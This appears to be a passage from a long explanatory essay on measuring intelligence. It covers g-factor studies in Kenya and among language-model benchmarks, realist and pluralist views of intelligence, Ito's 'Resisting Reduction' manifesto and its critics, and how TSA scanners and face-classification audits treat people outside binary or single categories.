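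With 85 children, correlations between about −0.21 and 0.21 can easily arise by chance, so a weak negative correlation would be poor evidence that the two kinds of knowledge compete. But if the herbal test drew on *g* as strongly as most mental tests do, the correlation should have been clearly positive, and a sample of 85 is large enough to show that it was not. One ordinary explanation is that children who spend their days at school have less time to learn about plants from their elders. A defender of *g* can reasonably say that knowledge reflects ability only among people who had similar chances to acquire it. That argument also applies to the vocabulary questions in a standard intelligence test.

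Warne is suspicious of the Kenyan data. He and Burningham concluded that two articles, with samples of 85 and 86, described the same children, and that one article's correlation table had a mathematical defect, which missing data or a copying error could explain. They also analysed data sets from several researchers who doubt *g*, including Sternberg, and found a general factor in all but three. The Kenyan data were among those with a general factor. The Kenyan study's own result can also be true, because a general factor can account for scores on most of the tests in a set but not on one of them.

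People also differ in what they mean by intelligence. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (2001) examined the concepts the Luo people of rural Kenya use to judge one another, and how these relate to Western ones. Their language, DhoLuo, has several words related to intelligence: *rieko* for knowledge and skill, *luoro* for respect, *winjo* for understanding how to handle practical problems, and *paro* for initiative. A school examination tests *rieko* fairly well but *luoro* very poorly.

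Warne and Burningham reply that a survey of lay beliefs reveals no more about intelligence than a widespread belief in elves reveals about elves. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the Luo concepts as evidence about the structure of mental abilities, but a poor one to the question of what a test ought to include. Correlations alone cannot show whether respect belongs in a measure of intelligence, and English speakers who leave it out are also following a custom.

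Studies among the Kpelle of Liberia suggest that test-takers and testers may also disagree about which answer is clever. The psychologists Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and colleagues asked farmers to sort familiar objects into groups, and expected them to put food with food and tools with tools. Many farmers instead grouped things that people use together, such as a knife and an orange, and explained that a wise person would do it this way. In Glick's account, an exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, and got separate piles of food and tools in response.

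The story is an anecdote and does not show how many farmers would have done the same. Still, it is a serious warning against comparing average scores between groups, which is one way people have used intelligence tests to sort one another. It does not show that *g* is absent among the Kpelle, because *g* concerns correlations between the scores of people who take the same tests. Warne and Burningham also separate the existence of *g* from comparisons between groups, and say that their results cannot support comparisons of ability between societies.

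### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in machines by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard. Many were near-copies, so they removed models with similar scores or names until 591 remained. Across 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge, a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. A more varied set of tests might give a lower figure, because several of the 12 came from one collection, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

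A smaller study from the same year, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), reached a different result. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. These factors may correlate with each other, so they do not rule out a general one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores that Artificial Analysis publishes for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It found one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

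This gives some support to a single ranking, since a model that does well on one of these benchmarks will probably do well on the rest. But if a factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the errors in its predictions still have half the standard deviation of the scores themselves. For scores with a standard deviation of 12 points, a typical error is 6 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

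A general factor also doesn't show that the models are very intelligent. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A general factor summarises differences between the members of a group, so it doesn't describe what goes on inside any one model. A group of identical models would have no general factor, however broad their abilities.

A strong common factor is almost inevitable among AI models because newer models tend to do better on every test. If children aged six to fourteen all took the same tests, the older ones would do better at everything, and reading would correlate strongly with running speed, though neither depends on the other. Suppose that average scores on five benchmarks rise from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years, and that within each year a model's strength on one benchmark is unrelated to its strength on another. If scores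 within a year have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between any two benchmarks across all three years will still be about 0.73, and the first component will account for 78 per cent of the variance.

Krakauer tested this explanation on 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, it accounted for 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the factor but does not fully explain it.

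Model size is another likely source. Companies release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones do better on nearly every test. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in a set of benchmark scores seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When a statistical model treated size separately from capabilities, this factor disappeared and the model fitted the data better. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing gains as size increased.

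Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of web text. A company that gathers more of this text, or filters it better, gives its model more history, algebra and code at once. Correlations produced this way would resemble those in Thomson's theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same material. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what a system has already learned.

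A model's size and training data help cause its scores, whereas a price index only summarizes prices. A believer in general intelligence can argue that size and training data raise scores by giving the model a general ability. But size could equally improve many separate skills, and the common factor in the scores would look the same either way.

### Did the factor weaken?

If one capacity lay behind the scores and developers were simply producing more of it, its share should stay high as models improve. Krakauer argues that the share has fallen, dividing the models into four periods and using four benchmarks, two of mathematics, one of general knowledge and one of programming.

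| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had all taken the same approach, using bigger networks and more data, and that their models then began to specialise.

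The fall to 64 per cent rests on four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, which is too few for a statistical test. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks, the first component explained at least 64 per cent of the variance in one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, so the figure means little.

A firmer comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The share fell from 92 per cent before April 2024 to 77 per cent in the following months. The first period lasted about thirteen months and the second about six, so steady improvement had more time to inflate the earlier figure, although Krakauer thinks both periods were too short for progress over time to explain the fall. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the periods. As models approach full marks on a benchmark,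 the differences between them shrink and chance errors matter more, which weakens correlations even if the models have not specialised.

After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as a further sign of specialisation, with trade-offs between abilities. Most of this follows from the subtraction itself. Once a model's general level is removed, a result above that level on one benchmark has to go with results below it on others. With five equally correlated benchmarks, the average remaining correlation is exactly −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. Difficult mathematics and difficult science still correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and difficult science correlated at −0.80. This is some evidence for separate abilities beneath the general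 factor, but there is little evidence that the factor itself has weakened.

Models can also have a strong general factor even when the tasks that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests of particular mental functions. One was a version of Raven's matrices, which involves working out the missing piece of a pattern. People got 81 per cent of the picture puzzles right but about 44 per cent of a version made of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. In a memory game that involved finding hidden tokens in boxes, people struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even though they had access to the full record.

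Overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, which is consistent with a general factor. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated with that average at only 0.09. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did poorly in the same conditions as people. The samples are small, the models are no longer current, and only 11 people played the memory game. Still, the results show that a benchmark total can miss an ability that psychologists regard as central to human intelligence.

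### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements about AI to two conceptions of intelligence. Intelligence realists hold that it is a single, universal capacity, which scientists can discover and use to rank very different systems. Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's success in every environment, belongs to this tradition. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no universal standard for ranking them. Most researchers hold views between these two.

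When scores rise steadily as developers build larger models, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on a particular set of benchmarks. Realists also tend to worry about superintelligence and look for general principles that would keep it under control, whereas pluralists tend to expect a variety of risks that need different remedies.

Neither position follows from *g*. A general factor among people would not show that people, ants and computers have different amounts of a single capacity. Intelligence pluralism is also independent of value pluralism, since someone can think that intelligence is one thing and still believe that justice and mercy are distinct values.

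Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with the desert ant, which lives in terrain with few landmarks and finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. If it goes 30 metres east and 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away in a straight line, roughly to the south-west. This method works very well in a desert but would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that there is no universally best way to navigate.

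Realists reply that both methods solve one abstract problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, and that the optimal solution depends on the terrain. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's mind. On their account, the ant follows chemical gradients, without planning a path, because doing so happened to help its ancestors survive.

This answer undermines the example. The desert ant was interesting because it tracked distances and directions, which an ant following a chemical trail would not need to do. If the desert ant does combine them into a route home, then "finding the way home" seems a fair description of what it does, and also of what a person with a compass does.

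The pluralist conclusion about ranking is also too strong. Things without a common unit may still be comparable, as Chang argues about values. A person, for example, is plainly better than a desert ant at learning an unfamiliar city. Pluralists can still reasonably reject a ranking of the two that doesn't specify what they are being ranked on.

A more serious objection is that pluralism makes the word "intelligence" nearly empty. If intelligence is any mental strategy that suits an organism to its surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling an animal intelligent means only that its species has survived. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, may be more useful to study. Pluralists could instead reserve the word for organisms that learn to deal with new situations, but that standard would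 apply across species, which is much of what the realists wanted.

Researchers can avoid the dispute for many practical purposes. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality, a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, without assuming that one capacity produces it. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can test a robot at all three games and report how broadly it succeeds without supposing that it contains a quantity of "athletic intelligence".

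According to Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, most benchmark designers seem to treat their questions as a sample of everything a skill involves. Psychologists usually treat the answers as effects of an underlying trait. The sampling approach makes fewer assumptions about what is inside the model, but no list of questions can cover every situation that calls for mathematical reasoning, let alone intelligence.

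## What did the "Resisting Reduction" essays argue?

In October 2017 Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, a design and technology research centre, published a manifesto called *Resisting Reduction*. It argued that modern societies pursue one kind of growth at the expense of nearly everything else, and that belief in all-powerful AI is the latest form of this habit. This complaint was much broader than the objection of pluralists about intelligence, who oppose ranking very different minds on a single scale. The manifesto led to an essay competition and then a book. Some writers who responded shared Ito's worry but found his alternative too narrow.

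### From many currencies to extended intelligence

*Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the version of the manifesto on Ito's website, starts with photosynthesis. Plants use sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into glucose and oxygen, which other living things use. Scientists often call such molecules "currencies" because cells pass them from one process to another. Unlike money, each is useful only to certain processes, and organisms have no "master currency" into which they could convert them all. Whenever a by-product became plentiful, other organisms evolved to consume it. Ito argues that over billions of years this produced systems that keep themselves stable while their parts constantly change.

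Ito argues that human societies are simple and fragile by comparison because they run mainly on money and power. In his account, companies and other institutions lose sight of their original missions and pursue exponential financial growth. He compares them to cancerous cells, which keep growing whatever their function, whereas healthy cells respond to their surroundings and may even destroy themselves if they stray into the wrong organ.

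The technological singularity is the idea that AI will improve exponentially, overtake human beings and make everything they have done seem insignificant. Ito argues that the worship of growth came first and turned into belief in the singularity once engineers had powerful computers. An early notice, Boing Boing's *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017), reversed this order and took him to mean that the belief is the root of the unrestrained pursuit of profit. Ito calls the belief a religion, but that doesn't affect whether it is true.

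Ito makes a more useful point about growth curves, and he is right that the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so rapid early progress can't show that growth will continue forever. Suppose one duckweed plant lands in each of two ponds. In the first, the number of plants doubles every day without limit. In the second, growth slows as the pond fills, up to a maximum of 1,000 plants. After three days both ponds have about 8 plants. After ten days the first has 1,024 and the second 506, and after twenty the first has over a million and the second 999. But early progress can't show where growth will stop either, and AI could follow an S-curve that levels off far above human ability.

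Ito then argues that designers are part of the systems they try to change, quoting the designer Kevin Slavin: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic." Suppose a motorway always takes 20 minutes and a side road takes 10 when empty, plus a minute for every hundred cars. A navigation app that finds the side road empty and sends 1,500 drivers down it gives them a 25-minute journey. This difficulty is real, but Ito goes too far in inferring from it that such systems are "unknowable". An engineer who allows for the app's own effect can send 500 drivers down the side road and save each of them five minutes.

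Ito dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests something separate from people and their surroundings. He prefers "extended intelligence", which treats people and machines as one system. For the library in the earlier example, this would mean judging the AI assistant together with the staff and readers who use it. An assistant that answers well could still leave the library worse off if the librarians stopped learning the collection, and a benchmark that tests the model alone would miss this. However, the idea does not rule out a single measure, since the managers could consider staff, readers and software together and still count only loans.

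Ito's objection to a single measure comes from his view of the larger system's purpose. He wants people to practice "participant design", changing the systems they belong to with humility rather than trying to control them, and to aim at flourishing.

### What Ito took from Wiener and Meadows

Ito wrote the manifesto after the literary agent John Brockman invited him to discuss Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating down because the room is too warm. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the feedback is positive, and the sound builds to a howl. Ito thinks Silicon Valley is more like the microphone, because financial success strengthens the beliefs of the people who achieved it and very little counteracts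 this.

Ito also takes his moral concern from Wiener, who warned against organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" and called corporations "machines of flesh and blood". Ito adds the big internet companies, which he calls "machines of bits". According to Ito, Wiener mostly described systems that a scientist could study, and an engineer regulate, from outside. Ito instead adopts second-order cybernetics, a later approach that includes the observer in the system.

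He borrowed the systems scientist Donella Meadows's ranking of ways to intervene in a system. She held that changing a system's numbers, or even its rules, usually achieves less than changing its goals or the assumptions behind them. The library's managers could give the assistant two points per loan instead of one, which would make almost no difference. They could limit how often it recommends the same thriller. Or they could decide that the library exists to serve as many kinds of reader as possible, which would give the staff reason to reconsider both the points and the limit.

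Ito concludes that culture offers the best hope of correction, and he expects the change to spread through music, fashion and spirituality more than through laws. Meadows' ranking only partly supports this, because a powerful intervention can still be hard to bring about or do harm. Eugenics, which Ito cites as a disaster of over-simplified science, deeply changed people's goals and assumptions.

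### Can an ecosystem tell people what to value?

Wiener observed that people can believe in progress as a fact without accepting it as an ethical principle. Ito quotes the remark with approval, but the same distinction applies to ecosystems. Even if nature has no master currency, that alone doesn't show that people should do without one.

Photosynthesis is an awkward model for a good society. When microbes first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, more than two billion years ago, the gas was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, although life did adapt. Ito accepts that a pandemic may also cause an extinction before growth slows and things settle down, but people who have to live through the adjustment can reasonably want something better.

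Nature may have a single measure of success, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Much of an ecosystem's variety would then come from organisms that compete on that one criterion while predators, rivals and scarce resources keep them in check. An economist could describe a market in much the same way, with every firm seeking profit and competition limiting them all. The lesson would then be to preserve competition, which doesn't require any one firm to have many goals.

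Gary Zhexi Zhang, one of the competition winners, warned against drawing political conclusions from the form of a network. Blockchains are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. In a passage quoted on the blog page *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, Zhang wrote that they had made money for bankers and venture capitalists but had so far failed to transfer power to the public. Zhang argued that a network without a centre still needs governance and is not the same as common ownership.

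Ito could fill the gap with an argument from resilience. Most people want their society to survive shocks, and a society with many kinds of institution may survive them better, as a farm with several crops may survive a blight that would ruin a farm with one. This is plausible in some cases and could be tested, but the manifesto offers little evidence beyond the comparison with nature. The argument would also give a value monist a reason to want diversity. A hedonist, for instance, can want many kinds of institution if they protect people from misery.

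Ito's alternative to growth also involves measurement. He defines flourishing as "a measure of vigor and health rather than scale or power", and proposes measuring how creatively a system adapts, how resilient it is and how interestingly it uses resources. He wants a "diverse array of measures" rather than another single number to replace money. But these measures can conflict. If a library becomes more resilient by closing its smallest branch, somebody has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss, and the manifesto includes no procedure for deciding.

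Some things that Ito condemns would also score well on the proposed measures. Tumours can evolve resistance to drugs and recruit blood vessels to feed themselves, so they would count as adaptive, resilient and inventive with resources. But a tumour's growth harms the patient, so any measure of flourishing needs a prior judgement about whose flourishing counts.

### A wider circle of relationships

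Four Indigenous scholars and artists wrote the essay that deals most directly with that judgement, *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018). They accept Ito's view that everything is connected but say he still puts humans at the centre. They cite his praise of the IEEE, an engineers' association, for designing AI guidelines around human well-being. This is slightly harsh, since Ito also wants people to flourish "in harmony with Nature". But he doesn't discuss whether anything other than a person could be owed respect for its own sake.

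In "Making Kin with the Machines," Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite propose a "circle of relationships" that includes animals, rocks and rivers, and eventually machines. They do not claim to speak for their communities, and they stress that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing. After a joint introduction, three of them write separately, each from a different tradition.

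Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii, begins with the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child. His parents buried him, and the kalo, or taro, that feeds the Hawaiian people grew from his body. They gave a second son the same name, and in Hawaiian tradition people care for the plant as an elder brother who feeds them in return. Some families still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a food made from kalo, is on the table. Arista suggests treating AI in a similar way, as something that should nourish people and that they have duties towards. The guiding idea is *pono*, which means correct, balanced and beneficial. Arista calls it a measure, but one that resists reduction to a single quantity because it requires judging the health of the land and the people together.

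The artist Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. The Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, and neither category is better. A record player is animate but a radio is not, and some toys become animate while a child plays with them. Everything in both categories has a place in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. Pechawis worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about AI that serves governments and corporations and follows the values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples. One remedy would be programming languages grounded in Cree thought, though Pechawis admits that Indigenous developers could produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

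Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist, argues that people don't need proof that a machine is intelligent before forming a relationship with it. In Lakota thought, stones can be ancestors that see, know and speak. A computer is made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with an AI system is also a relationship with the mines those materials came from. Kite describes the *huŋká* ceremony, in which people become relatives and take on obligations to each other, including generous gifts and a feast.

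Pechawis reports that people close to the project disagreed with it. At a dinner party in early 2018, Pechawis asked a group of mostly Native friends, from several nations, whether AIs could join the circle of kinship. Most were opposed, some vehemently. One guest later explained by email that people had already developed AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was more open, and immediately explained how one would address an AI that was a younger sibling. When asked whether he would accept one himself, he answered "yes, but with a proviso", and contrasted how he would treat a baby giraffe and his baby grandchild. He expected many Cree people to refuse outright.

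The guests' objection is serious, even though it comes from one dinner party rather than a survey. A company owns the assistant that the library rents, and can change or withdraw it whenever the contract allows. If the librarians felt they owed the assistant loyalty, the company could profit from that without owing them anything back. Kite's insistence on reciprocity partly answers this objection, because a fair relationship would have to include the company and the miners, but neither Kite nor the others explain how to make a company take part. Pechawis calls the guests' fears valid but still believes that Cree understanding makes the machines kin.

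The disagreement also matters for anyone who hopes to add "Indigenous values" to an AI system as a single item. Lewis and colleagues disagree with Ito about humans, and Pechawis' guests disagree with Pechawis about machines. A developer who consulted only one of these people would hear only one side of an argument. The four authors make a good case that Ito's idea of flourishing is incomplete, but they do not claim to have a working design and say they do not know whether such frameworks can become general guidelines.

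### From a competition to *Against Reduction*

In February 2018, the Media Lab and MIT Press invited essays in response to the manifesto. More than 260 people entered, and ten winning essays each received $10,000, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. One of the winners, Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, agreed with Ito about profit but denied that capitalism alone explains the damage.

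MIT Press planned a book for 2019. A bookseller's listing for *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2020) names Ito as editor of a collection containing the manifesto and nine responses. Ito resigned from MIT on September 7, 2019, as Reif (2019) announced in *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab*, after a magazine article about the lab's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The book came out in October 2021 as *Against Reduction* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021), listing ten authors and no editor. It contains seven of the winning essays, an introduction by Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, and Ito's manifesto as an appendix. Neither the bookseller's listing nor the publisher's description of the later book explains the change.

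The publisher also softens the message in its description, which still urges readers to resist some reduction but says that "we need not always resist reduction", because simplifying helps people interpret complicated situations, and that the trick is to know when and how. This is a sensible correction to the manifesto's title. In their *Introduction* to another collection, *The Case for Reduction*, Holzhey and Schillinger (2022) note that critics treat "reductive" as one of the most devastating charges, while calling something "irreducible" gives it instant dignity. A bus map that leaves out the hills is reductive and serves most passengers well, but it fails a wheelchair user who has to get home from the stop, so whether the omission matters depends on who is using the map and for what.

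The word "reduction" also has a technical meaning that the manifesto doesn't distinguish from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that when philosophers say heat reduces to the energy of moving molecules, they mean the molecules are in some sense more basic. A physicist can accept this without thinking that only molecules matter.

In the last essay of *Against Reduction*, Vafa Ghazavi, then a doctoral student at Oxford, applies Ito's complaint to moral philosophy. Ghazavi argues that standard theories of justice depend on identifying a wrongdoer and a wrongful act, so they miss harms that many people cause together while each follows the accepted rules. Suppose a hundred libraries each buy 12 copies of every new Somali novel, and the publisher needs to sell 1,000 to cover its costs. After looking at their loan figures, all the libraries cut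 their orders to 8. Sales fall from 1,200 to 800, and the publisher gives up. If one library had kept its order at 12, sales would have been 804, still too few, so no library's decision made a difference on its own.

Ghazavi's answer, "systems justice", builds on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility does not imply guilt, and each person's share depends on factors like their power and ability to act with others. The libraries, for example, could agree on a joint minimum order. Because nobody can fully predict how a social system will respond, Ghazavi wants institutions to experiment and actively look for the harms they cause.

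When everyone shares a responsibility, no one in particular may have a duty to act. Ghazavi cites Hannah Arendt's version of this objection and replies that direct liability should remain alongside the shared kind. Ghazavi admits that it's hard to say exactly who should do what, and treats some ambiguity as unavoidable, but a regulator deciding between the AI company, the library and the publisher would need more guidance. The argument works better as a criticism of judging each choice by its separate effect. That criticism adds something to Ito's argument, because the harm in the library case would persist even if every library had several goals.

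### What computers can do and what is worth doing

Ito makes two kinds of claim about AI that need separate tests. The first is about what computation can achieve. He mocks the belief that computers will handle "the messiness of the real world" as they have handled other problems, and writes that more computation makes us "more computationally powerful" but not more intelligent.

That contrast looks much weaker in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification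 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Saying that this work took no intelligence would deprive the word of most of its ordinary meaning.

Mathematics is not messy in Ito's sense, though, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check it. Weather is a better test. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, so computers are making progress with messy physical systems too. Ito's argument is stronger for social systems because, unlike hurricanes, drivers, investors and library readers may all react to predictions about them. The traffic example shows that such reactions make prediction harder but not impossible.

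Ito also underestimated how hard computers would become to understand. The manifesto describes digital computation as a "knowable, controllable" system, in contrast to the world outside. In a later article, *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, he changed this to "seemingly knowable". That was wise, because developers still have only imperfect methods for understanding and monitoring the models they build.

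The other claim is that growth and power are not the goals most worth pursuing, and no proof or forecast could refute it. An AI system could predict exactly how many people would borrow Somali novels without settling how much a Somali collection is worth. In the manifesto, Ito blurs the two claims when he faults eugenics for over-simplifying genetics. The science was mistaken, but forced sterilisation and murder would have been just as wrong if heredity had been as simple as the eugenicists thought.

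New abilities can still affect what people should choose, because they change what people give up when they choose. If faster AI research leads to a treatment for a fatal disease, anyone who wants to slow that research to make society more balanced has to consider the patients who would die waiting. Ito says almost nothing about such losses, or about what economic growth has already done for health and education. A defender of growth can accept all the values he lists as neglected and still think more growth is the best way to secure them for people who lack medicine or schools.

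## How can a design exclude people who do not fit its categories?

In his manifesto, Joichi Ito objected to judging everything by money and growth. The design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who won a prize in the essay competition that followed, began with a much smaller reduction, the choice between two buttons on an airport scanner.

### Two buttons at the airport

In June 2017 Costanza-Chock was flying home to Boston from Detroit. The airport scanned passengers with millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and bounce off skin and hidden objects. Before each scan, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer looked at the passenger and pressed a button for male or female. As Costanza-Chock describes it, the software then compared the passenger's shape with a statistical norm for that sex. A yellow block appeared on an outline of a body wherever the two differed too much.

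Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and transfeminine, and sets off the alarm whether the officer presses "male" or "female", because the chest differs from the male norm and the groin from the female norm. That day the scanner flagged the groin, which meant a search by hand. The rules called for a man to search men and a woman to search women, so the officers had to apply the same two categories again, with no option for someone who is neither. A male officer came over without asking what Costanza-Chock preferred. A female officer stopped him, asked, and did the search herself in front of the queue.

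This is one passenger's account, but official interviews support its main points. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited four airports for its report *Aviation Security* (2022). Officers there said they pressed a blue or pink button depending on how a passenger looked. Officers in all 12 discussion groups said they had seen the machines alarm frequently on transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. ProPublica found that 298, or 5 per cent, of the civil rights complaints TSA received between January 2016 and April 2019 concerned the screening of transgender people. Advocates for Trans Equality's *Travel & Airport Security* cites a 2015 survey in which 43 per cent of transgender respondents who had recently gone through airport security reported a problem related to their gender. The respondents were volunteers,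 so the true share could be higher or lower.

Some officers told GAO that none of this was discrimination, because the machine alarms at anything it can't identify, including baggy clothes and sequins, and an officer then has to check that it isn't a weapon. That describes their job fairly, and it shows that a design can single people out without anyone intending it. But passengers can't avoid every trigger as easily as they can avoid wearing sequins.

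### What TSA changed

In June 2022, the TSA told officers that they could scan a passenger again with the other button if the passenger disclosed a different gender. This could help a transgender woman whom an officer had taken for a man, but it would not help Costanza-Chock, who sets off the alarm with either button.

A larger change removed the buttons. TSA (2022) announced that Congress had provided $18.6 million to finish and install software that would scan everyone the same way. Dropping the category did not automatically reduce searches. According to GAO, groin searches increased in early tests at two airports, though TSA said later tests found no statistically significant increase.

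By June 2023 the new software was running at about 340 airports. TSA then checked about 20 of them and told GAO that half as many passengers were patted down as in the previous year's assessment. The decrease continued through fiscal year 2024, and TSA planned further updates for 2026. TSA's *Transgender Passengers* reports a 50 per cent fall in false alarms, a related but different measure.

These figures cover all passengers, so they don't measure how much the change helped the people who had complained. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 passengers set off the alarm every time, and the other 9,900 set off 900 alarms between them. If better software cuts those 900 alarms to 400, the total falls by half, from 1,000 to 500, but the first 100 passengers are still searched on every trip. GAO has kept open its recommendation that TSA assess whether its screening complies with its own rules against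 discrimination.

TSA officials said they had not collected more data because of limited resources, privacy and doubts about reliability. Privacy is a hard problem because someone has to record who is transgender to find out how well the new scanner works for transgender passengers, and many travellers would not want that in a government file. Removing a category from a machine can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

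Pat-downs still use two categories, and the government has since made them stricter. TSA's earlier guidance let passengers ask for an officer of the gender they identified with. Since February 2025, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained and WSB-TV reported on, pat-downs have depended on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer. The documents also barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs. TSA's regulations replaced "gender" with "sex" that May, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations*. A transgender officer challenged the ban in *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026). *Judge Rules Transgender TSA Agents Can Perform Pat Downs* (Schlappig, 2026) reports that a judge found in December 2026 that DHS had discriminated against transgender officers.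 The complaint concerned officers' work rather than the treatment of passengers, who may now go through a scanner that ignores gender and, if it alarms, be patted down according to their "biological sex".

### Checking one attribute at a time

TSA's total covers everyone, and an auditor might try to improve on it by comparing men with women, or lighter-skinned people with darker-skinned people. Even this can miss a large difference. Suppose a system serves four groups of equal size and makes these errors:

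| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average error rate is 10 per cent for both men and women, and for both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. An auditor who checks sex and then skin colour will find no gap, although half the users face an error rate of 20 per cent and the other half face none. The harm depends on the combination of sex and skin colour, which separate averages do not show.

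The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the same problem in American courts in 1989 and named it intersectionality. In one case she discussed, Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off workers in order of seniority. The court found no discrimination against women, because the company had hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. It would not let the plaintiffs combine the two claims. Costanza-Chock argues that most audits of algorithms make the same mistake and should routinely test combinations of categories.

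The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and ran them through commercial software that classified faces as male or female. IBM's software misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Checking gender and skin tone separately would have understated the problem but still revealed it, since the error rate was 20.3 per cent for all women and 22.4 per cent for all darker-skinned people. The errors were concentrated in one group, so they did not cancel out as they do in the table above.

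Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had seen the first results, and added two companies that the first audit had left out. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

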